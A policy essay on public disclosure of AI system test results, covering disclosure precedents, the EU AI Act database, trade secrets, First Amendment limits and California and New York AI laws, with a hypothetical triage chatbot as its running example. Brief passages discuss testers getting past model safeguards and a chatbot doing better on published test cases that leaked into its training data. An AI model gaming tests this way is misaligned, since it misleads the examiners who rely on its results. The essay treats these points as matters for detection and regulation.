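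In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that admissions still fell clearly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* answered that adding two more years of earlier data removed the effect, and that such spillovers would undermine the original comparison anyway. The critics have the stronger argument, because the spillover explanation requires the cards to have cut illness by as much, and at the same moment, in counties that had no new cards, some of them more than 100 miles away.

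The illness figure therefore can't support a case for publication. The critics didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores, so the evidence that diners reacted still stands. It remains uncertain whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

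How authorities present information seems to matter a great deal. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. When Yelp displayed hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9%, and a restaurant that had received one warning was less likely to receive another.

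A clinic choosing a triage chatbot is in a worse position than these diners, because it chooses on behalf of its patients, who bear the risk. It might still respond to a single line, worded the same way for every product, stating that the chatbot tells one in 200 heart-attack patients to stay at home. It probably wouldn't respond to a 40-page statement. Published results can also tempt firms to avoid difficult customers. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that report cards for heart surgery left people worse off overall because of how hospitals selected patients. A chatbot provider judged by its yearly number of missed heart attacks might likewise avoid selling to clinics with many elderly patients.

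### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

A few skilled outsiders can catch mistakes if they have the complete file. The antidepressant trials show how much difference a complete file can make. A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data. Journals had no comparable rule, so a company could publish a disappointing trial with a different emphasis or not publish it at all.

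*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about the same trials. The trials covered 12 drugs and involved 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Journals agreed | Journals presented it as positive | No publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
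| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA had judged 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average, but the effect looked about a third larger in the articles than in the FDA's data (0.41 against 0.31 on a standard scale). Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to companies not submitting their bad results and how much to editors rejecting them.

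The FDA, the examiner in this case, had all the data when it approved the drugs, but doctors had a distorted picture of them. The study is strong evidence that an examiner's files can correct what firms and journals tell the public, but it doesn't show that outsiders correct examiners. The study also shows that a file needs to be easy to get. For the eight older drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained under freedom of information law. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the agency's website.

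Official files can have gaps too. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the FDA's documents on six antidepressants, obtained by request, lacked the average changes in patients' symptoms for nine trials. All nine had failed to show a significant benefit. A drug company's website had the figures for four of them.

Journals have since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs and 30 trials. They found that journals accurately reported 47% of the trials without a positive result, up from 11%, and exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. In the years between, public registration of trials became common and a 2007 law required companies to report results, and both changes may have helped. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because only 15 of the newer trials lacked a positive result.

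AI providers can do what the drug companies did, because they choose which results go into a system card. Publishing the whole registration statement would reveal missing results only if it included a list of planned tests that the provider filed before running them, because outsiders would otherwise have nothing to compare the results with.

One case suggests that outsiders can catch faults in AI systems. Epic, which supplies record systems to American hospitals, sold a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records and found that it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than Epic had implied in its documents. Epic disputed the findings. The researchers could check the program because they had their own patients' records,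 which most outsiders don't have. A published statement would at least have told other hospitals how Epic had tested it.

### What the FDA's device summaries leave out

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the AI devices it lets onto the market, and makers using the 510(k) route can write the summary themselves. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues read the documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these, 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, 81.6% didn't report the patients' ages, and 46.1% gave detailed results of the performance studies.

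*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 items, including the training and testing data and the device's accuracy. The average score was 3.3, and it rose by less than one point after the FDA issued principles for good practice in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries mentioned no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance.

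The full application stays confidential, so the examiner may have seen figures that the summary leaves out. But a hospital with many elderly patients can't tell from most of these summaries whether the maker tested its device on anyone over 70. For TriageTalk, the equivalent missing figures would be the separate results for women.

Even summaries with little detail have been useful. Lee and colleagues could link missing clinical validation to recalls only because the FDA had published something about each device. More complete summaries would have let them test other explanations, such as a small number of test cases or data from a single hospital. Publishing these would take the maker very little work, since it already has the figures.

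### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, depends almost entirely on publication. Employers must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The main result is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people of a given race or sex divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

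According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on a bad ratio. So the pressure to change has to come from applicants, journalists and lawyers who read the summaries.

Few audits have been published. Wright and colleagues found 18, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 across the law's first six months. Because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, readers can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is withholding an audit or isn't covered, just as they can't tell whether a silent chatbot provider is withholding test results or never ran a test.

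Publishing a bad ratio carries a risk for the employer that silence may not. The same National Law Review article explains that New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims based on discriminatory effects, whatever the employer intended. A posted ratio of 0.6 would help anyone bringing such a claim. Fines for not posting start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation and later ones can cost up to $1,500, so a year of unlawful use could in theory cost more than $500,000. An employer deciding whether to post has to consider both the fines and the chance of being caught.

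For two years that chance was small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. In a sample of 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one possible violation and the comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that carried the comptroller's announcement, adds that the department had most trouble where employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI. It also reports that applicants often didn't know that software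 had screened them, which meant they couldn't complain about it.

The audits that employers did publish may not mean much either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If a tool passes half of the men and half of the women, and recruiters then interview men at twice the rate of women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1 for the tool but 0.5 for the whole process. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits done under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data and the groups covered. They run a company that sells auditing software, so they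 have an interest in stricter rules, but their findings are consistent with the gaps in the legal text.

Hardly anyone was watching in New York, so its experience doesn't refute the claim that firms behave better when people watch them. It suggests that a duty to publish needs enforcement like any other duty. The city may now provide that enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) says that the department has a larger budget and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. If many more audits appear, researchers could for the first time test whether employers with poor ratios change their tools.

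### Judging the regulator

The comptroller's staff could check the city's work because the law required public posting. They looked at the same companies as the department and got a different answer. The critics of the Los Angeles study also relied on public records, building much of their case on official disease reports that the state had been compiling since the 1960s. If California had kept those reports secret, cities might still be citing the 20% figure with no way for anyone to find the outbreak behind it.

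Publication also helps people learn about products as a class. Suppose TriageTalk's ten errors included five among 700 women and five among 1,300 men. Its miss rate would be almost twice as high for women, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. If five providers published results with the same pattern, the combined gap would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, and the examiner would have good reason to ask every provider for separate results for women and men. But nobody could combine the files if each provider chose its own cases and its own definition of a heart attack.

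A regulator could do this pooling without publishing anything. McKernon and colleagues expect a register of advanced models to help governments forecast abilities, spot dangers and write better rules, and they recommend that it be "pragmatically confidential". Officials who can read the confidential entries would get all of those benefits. The scheme still needs some disclosure, because firms that use a model would have to verify that its developer has registered it, and they couldn't do that if the list were wholly secret.

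If the register is confidential, outsiders can't judge the officials. China publishes the names of the AI services that have completed its filing but not their safety assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to a state-owned company and a start-up. The American security review is even less open, since the White House hasn't said which models it covers. If examiners had to publish each decision with reasons, outsiders could compare cases.

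### The European database

The EU AI Act sets up a public database for the high-risk uses in Annex III, and Annex VIII lists what each entry must contain for each kind of system.

| | Ordinary high-risk system | System whose provider claims an exemption | Policing, migration and border control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the entry | Everyone | Everyone | The Commission and certain national authorities |
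| Provider, product name, purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countries where it is on sale | Yes | No longer | Yes |
| Data it uses and how it works, in brief | Yes | No | No |
| Notified body's certificate, if any | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Condition for the exemption | n/a | Yes | No |
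| Reasons for claiming it | n/a | No longer | No |

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register, linking to the provider's entry and summarising their assessment of how the system affects people's rights. This should let a resident find out that the local welfare office uses a particular scoring tool. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and medical devices have a separate European database. TriageTalk would therefore appear in the AI database only if its provider also sold it for emergency triage.

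An entry contains no test reports and no estimate of harm. But the instructions for use have to state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous, so an outsider would at least learn the claimed accuracy. A journalist could find out which hiring tools are on sale in Spain, and a researcher could compare claimed accuracy with results from a real workplace. They would not have enough information to repeat the provider's tests.

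The entries with the least information are for systems used on people who have the least choice. Someone wrongly flagged by a border system can't look up the system, and the officials who can read its entry won't find its data or logic described there. They can demand the technical documentation from the provider, but nothing in the entry gives them a reason to.

The 2026 Omnibus removed the two items marked "no longer" in the table. The Commission had proposed abolishing the entry for self-exempted systems, but Parliament and the member states kept it in this shorter form. Providers save only the work of pasting in a summary, while outsiders lose the chance to compare the reasons providers give for exempting 50 hiring tools and report the implausible ones. Providers don't have to make any entries until the high-risk rules for Annex III apply in December 2027, so legislators still have time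 to restore the summary.

### What to publish for whom

Publication can make a statement worse. A firm that expects plaintiffs' lawyers and rivals to read its file has a reason to write it vaguely, or to avoid tests whose results it might have to admit. TriageTalk's provider states that it never tested the system with patients who suggest their own diagnosis. That is the most useful line in its statement, but a cautious lawyer would delete it. The law could make concealing such a gap riskier than admitting it by leaving firms open to claims over any gap they concealed, as American securities law does, and by letting the examiner reject a statement that doesn't list what the firm left untested.

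It also helps to publish different things for different readers. For TriageTalk, leaving aside trade secrets and dangerous detail, the authority could publish four items:

| Reader | What they would get |
|---|---|
| Clinics and patients | One line in standard wording: "Tells about 1 in 200 heart-attack patients to stay at home. Nurses: about 1 in 140." |
| Doctors and statisticians | The list of tests that the provider filed in advance, and the result of each |
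| Researchers comparing products | Results by sex, age and language, in a common format |
| Legislators and journalists | The examiner's decision with reasons, and the number of missed heart attacks each month after sale |

Each item serves one of the four claims. The evidence is weakest for the standard line, because nobody knows whether clinics would act on it. It is strongest for the list of tests, which would be useful even if only a few people read it.

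The spam filter needs no public statement, because an office can judge it by its own junk folder, and a published miss rate for fraudulent invoices would interest criminals more than offices. The general-purpose model needs nearly all of this disclosure, but no single figure on a label can describe a product that goes into both talking bears and triage lines. Its buyers are other firms, and many have engineers who can read a long file, so full test results would be more useful to them than to any patient. If its maker published them, TriageTalk's provider could see how readily the model agrees with users before building a triage line on it.

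## What may be withheld from the public

Publishing a general-purpose model's full test results would help firms such as TriageTalk's provider, but it might also help rivals and criminals. Opponents of publication argue that it gives away trade secrets, assists people who want to cause harm, spoils tests and encourages vague drafting. In the United States, requiring publication may also violate the constitutional right to free speech. Each objection applies much more to some parts of a registration statement than to others.

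### The learning algorithm as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The learning algorithm is the clearest example in a registration statement. Two companies can buy the same chips and collect similar text, so one company's lead may come largely from knowing which training methods work. Disclosure can shorten that lead, and a law requiring it would leave the company no choice. In January 2025 DeepSeek voluntarily described how it had trained its R1 model to reason, and within weeks other groups had reproduced parts of the method.

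But outsiders need much less detail than a rival would. A doctor has enough to question the chatbot's advice after reading in TriageTalk's statement that answers were rewarded when patients rated them helpful. A rival learns very little from this, because OpenAI publicly described a similar reward when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The rival would want to know how much the reward counted, how the company chose its 40,000 conversations and which methods failed, and a public summary can omit all of that. Under American drug law, the FDA similarly publishes its reviews of a new drug's trials but keeps the manufacturing process confidential.

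California has applied the same idea to training data. Under Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, developers of generative AI must post a summary of their data that covers its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law doesn't require them to reveal a model's weights or architecture, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries. An illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset a company used and when it collected the data, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

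A company may still claim that forced disclosure takes its property, in which case the American government would have to compensate it. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had filed with the government, the Supreme Court held that the company could claim compensation for disclosure if the law had promised secrecy when it filed the data, but not if the law already allowed disclosure.

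Drug makers made a broader claim against Oregon, which requires them to report pricing information and can publish their trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). It reasoned that companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. The drug makers' association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case, objecting that under this reasoning a manufacturer could never claim compensation. Legislators can reduce the legal risk by specifying, before anyone files, which parts of a statement officials will publish.

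### Help for people who want to cause harm

A criminal who sends fraudulent invoices could use the spam filter's update rule to work out how many corrections it takes to get them through. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, since he could buy the filter and experiment. A limit on how far one user can change the filter would protect the office even if he had read the rule. But the rule may still be withheld, because publishing it would save him work and office managers have no use for it.

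The problem is harder with general-purpose models. Suppose testers got past one model's safeguards in six hours and another's in 60 hours. Publishing both figures would help buyers choose the safer model, but it would also help criminals choose which one to attack.

Many security researchers who find a hole in a program tell the maker first and publish the details after a set period, often 90 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed the hole. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the problem quiet indefinitely. An AI regulator could treat successful attacks on AI systems the same way. This would not work for downloaded models, because the maker can't fix the copies. For those, the regulator could disclose that the safeguards fail but withhold the method.

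### Tests whose questions leak

If TriageTalk's 2,000 heart-attack cases became public, they could end up in the next version's training data and spoil the test. This could happen by accident, since training data often includes pages copied from the web.

The regulator can publish how doctors wrote the cases, what share of the cases concern women or elderly patients, and a few examples, and keep the other cases secret. After each test, it can publish the used cases and replace them. TriageTalk's plan for updates requires 2,000 new cases every three months. If a doctor needs ten minutes to write and check each case, the work would take about 333 hours and cost about $67,000 at $200 an hour. Five providers sharing the same cases would pay about $13,000 each.

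Published cases can also help expose cheating. Suppose a chatbot misses one of 1,000 published cases and eight of 1,000 secret cases of the same kind. If it had no special advantage on the published cases, it would do better on them by at least this much only about 2% of the time. The examiner would have good reason to ask whether the published cases were in the training data.

### Statements written to avoid lawsuits

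Lawyers have a reason to keep a company's public statements vague, since investors may sue over misleading ones. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It also had to report what had actually happened to federal and state regulators, but the public got the full account only after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a judge let key claims go ahead.

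Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, conclude from the judge's reasoning that precise words are riskier than vague ones. Cruise had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". Investors could sue over "Level 4", which an engineering standard defines, but not over "fully driverless".

A firm can also be sued when what it tells the public differs from what it files with the state. The judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps large enough for investors to allege that the company had knowingly misled them. Three partners at the law firm Cooley expect new AI laws to produce many more records that plaintiffs can compare with companies' public statements.

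Companies are advised to keep their terms consistent, to check public statements for words like "all" and "fully", and to prefer plain language that nobody can measure against a legal definition. According to the same advice, courts often treat general claims about safety as mere promotion. The advice is sensible for a company, but a reader can't do much with a statement like "patient safety guides everything we do".

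A regulator can limit vagueness by asking for numbers in fixed fields, such as "Heart-attack cases tested: 2,000. Told to stay at home: 10." If the provider filled in a single form and marked which parts it wanted withheld, the public version could omit information but couldn't contradict the private one. Providers might respond by making the private version vaguer too, but the examiner can refuse a form with empty or evasive answers.

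### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people or companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that judges apply, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (few laws pass) |
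| *Central Hudson* | For speech connected with commerce | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome (most laws pass) |

*Zauderer*, decided in 1985, concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would pay no fee if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Judges treated most factual disclosures required of businesses as equally harmless until 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled against a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres, finding that abortion was a controversial topic.

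Companies have since argued that many other disclosures are controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld a city's warning about radiation from phones carried in pockets. In 2024 it blocked California from requiring social media firms to report how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, and from requiring online services to report the risks they pose to children. The reports on children would have gone to officials and stayed confidential, so filing a statement privately doesn't necessarily avoid the constitutional problem. Courts have also rejected compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, where the science was disputed.

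Courts have more recently been willing to uphold disclosure rules about a company's own products. The Ninth Circuit applied the middle test to Oregon's drug price law and upheld it, though one judge thought the part on pricing strategy failed strict scrutiny. On 9 November 2026 the same court let California require large companies to report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requiring them to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, or to assess the financial risks of climate change, was likely unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges considered the risk assessments predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

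A registration statement contains both kinds of information. The ten missed heart attacks in 2,000 tests are a fact about the provider's own product, but the forecast of two deaths a year is a prediction. A court might well uphold a duty to publish the forecast, since it concerns a product on sale rather than a political dispute. But the cancer warnings show that scientific doubt may be enough to defeat such a duty. The legislator could avoid most of this risk by requiring the provider to publish the counts and the regulator to publish the forecast in its own name. In the emissions case, the court mentioned state estimates as a less burdensome alternative to making companies guess other firms' figures.

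The first real test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the law regulates commercial speech because it gives the public information for choosing between models. He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because *Zauderer* had grown out of misleading advertising. He also said it was too early to judge whether the law demands more than necessary, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

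xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling could undermine other disclosure laws. Free-speech advocates are not all on the company's side, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports transparency because it helps people to make informed decisions. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the rulings on drug prices and climate. They had published no decision by 28 November.

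### What California and New York require

Laws in California and New York already separate what the public sees from what only officials see. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties, two to publish information and two to report to the state. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has nearly the same structure and uses California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and, for large developers, $500m in yearly revenue.

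| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework, large developers only | Published, and reviewed yearly | Published, and reviewed yearly |
| Report on each new model | Published by the time of release | Published by the time of release |
| Risks from the developer's internal use, large developers only | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
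| Critical safety incidents | To the state within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| Main owners, large developers only | Not required | Filed with the state, and renewed at least every two years |

In New York, a smaller developer's report on a new model must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It doesn't have to include test results. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. The third example product would fall under both laws once its training passed 10^26 operations, but its provider earns too little to count as a large developer and could comply without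 telling the public anything about safety. Neither law would require the provider of the patient chatbot to report heart attacks that it misses.

In New York, reports on incidents and internal risks are exempt from freedom of information requests. From 2028, officials will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Very few companies train models this large, so the report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

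### Who decides what to black out

In both states, developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These redactions apply only to published documents. Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, worries about reports to the state that contain information a developer has licensed from another company under a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so a developer can usually avoid the problem by including that exception in its next contract.

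A more serious weakness is that the developer makes the first decision about its own redactions. The New York rule requires the developer to keep the hidden text but doesn't require the developer to file it, so an official who wants to check a redaction has to ask for the text. An examiner in a certification scheme would already have the complete file and could reject a bad redaction before publication.

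In 2025 Anthropic published its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which would regulate Anthropic itself. It would also require companies to identify redactions and briefly justify them, but it would let them withhold "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets. That phrase could cover almost anything a company wants to keep private, including disappointing test results. The proposal also doesn't require redactions to be necessary. Some of its provisions are demanding, such as the requirement for a named officer responsible for compliance, but its redaction rule is looser than either state's.

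The term "trade secret" can cover a lot, because a company may argue that rivals would benefit from knowing which of its experiments failed. Legislators could prevent such a broad reading by listing the items that nobody may redact, starting with the results of tests for harm to users.

### Three levels of access

A certification law could give three groups different levels of access to the registration statement. The public would get a summary, and the examiner would get the full file. Researchers accredited by the regulator would get controlled access to much of what the summary leaves out. The EU already has a similar arrangement for the largest online platforms, which must give data to researchers whom a national authority has vetted.

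The regulator, not the provider, should accredit the researchers and exclude anyone who works for a rival. The researchers would study the files on the regulator's computers and take away their conclusions but no documents. The regulator would check their draft for secrets by a fixed deadline, and the provider could comment on it but not veto it.

For TriageTalk, the division might look like this:

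| Item | Public summary | Accredited researchers also see | Only the examiner also sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Everything, with a fingerprint of the weights | – | – |
| Uses | Everything | – | – |
| Category | Everything | – | – |
| Underlying model | Its name and public registration | – | The maker's confidential file |
| Data and compute added | 40,000 conversations, 61% with men; about 10^20 operations | Breakdown by age, sex and clinic, without names | Names of the 12 clinics |
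| Learning algorithm | What the training rewarded; weights fixed after sale | How much each reward counted | Exact training settings, on request |
| Safety tests | All totals, with the nurses' results | Results for each case, by sex and age | Questions still in use |
| Not tested | Everything | – | – |
| Expected harm | The regulator's estimate, 7 to 28 heart-attack patients told to stay at home each year | The provider's estimate and calculations | – |
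| Safeguards | The 60 danger signs; results with and without the rule | Weaknesses that the provider has fixed | Weaknesses that it hasn't fixed |
| Monitoring | The suspension rule and the monthly total of missed heart attacks | Results by clinic, without names | Identifiable hospital records |
| Signature | Name and position | – | – |

If the provider publishes its chatbot's list of danger signs, a doctor who reads it may notice a missing symptom, and a rival that copied it would have a safer chatbot. The provider might object to rivals copying the list, but it could keep its lead in other ways, such as better training.

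The controlled level matters most for the learning algorithm and the individual test results. A researcher could pool several providers' test results and compare how the providers reward reassuring answers, which no single provider could do. But a researcher could still leak a secret despite the risk of losing accreditation, and the process would be too slow for a clinic that has to choose a chatbot this month.

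The public would see less of the file for the general-purpose model. It could learn whether the model gives significant help with weapons and whether its safeguards worked, but only the examiner and a few researchers with security clearance would see the questions and answers behind those results.

### Reviews with secret criteria

Under this design, the public always knows which products need a check and what the examiner looks for. The White House review under Executive Order 14409 keeps both secret. A reasonable security argument for this secrecy is that a published threshold for hacking ability might show hostile governments what American agencies can detect and what they fear. A developer could also tune its model to score just below the threshold.

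De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. She points out that American export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified assessments. Officials published the encryption key length that triggered a review, so companies knew when they needed permission, but kept their assessment methods secret. An AI regulator could likewise publish the types of ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. Developers could tune a model to a single exact published score, but this danger is much smaller if officials publish only the type of ability and can add new tests.

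De Mooy also wants officials to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, and to announce any restriction promptly, along with the basis for it. These disclosures seem unlikely to help a foreign spy much. She reports that about 100 organisations have early access to restricted models under unpublished criteria, and that the export-control order kept Anthropic's most advanced models offline for 19 days. A clinic whose chatbot ran on one of those models would have had no published rule to plan around and no way to know when the service would return.
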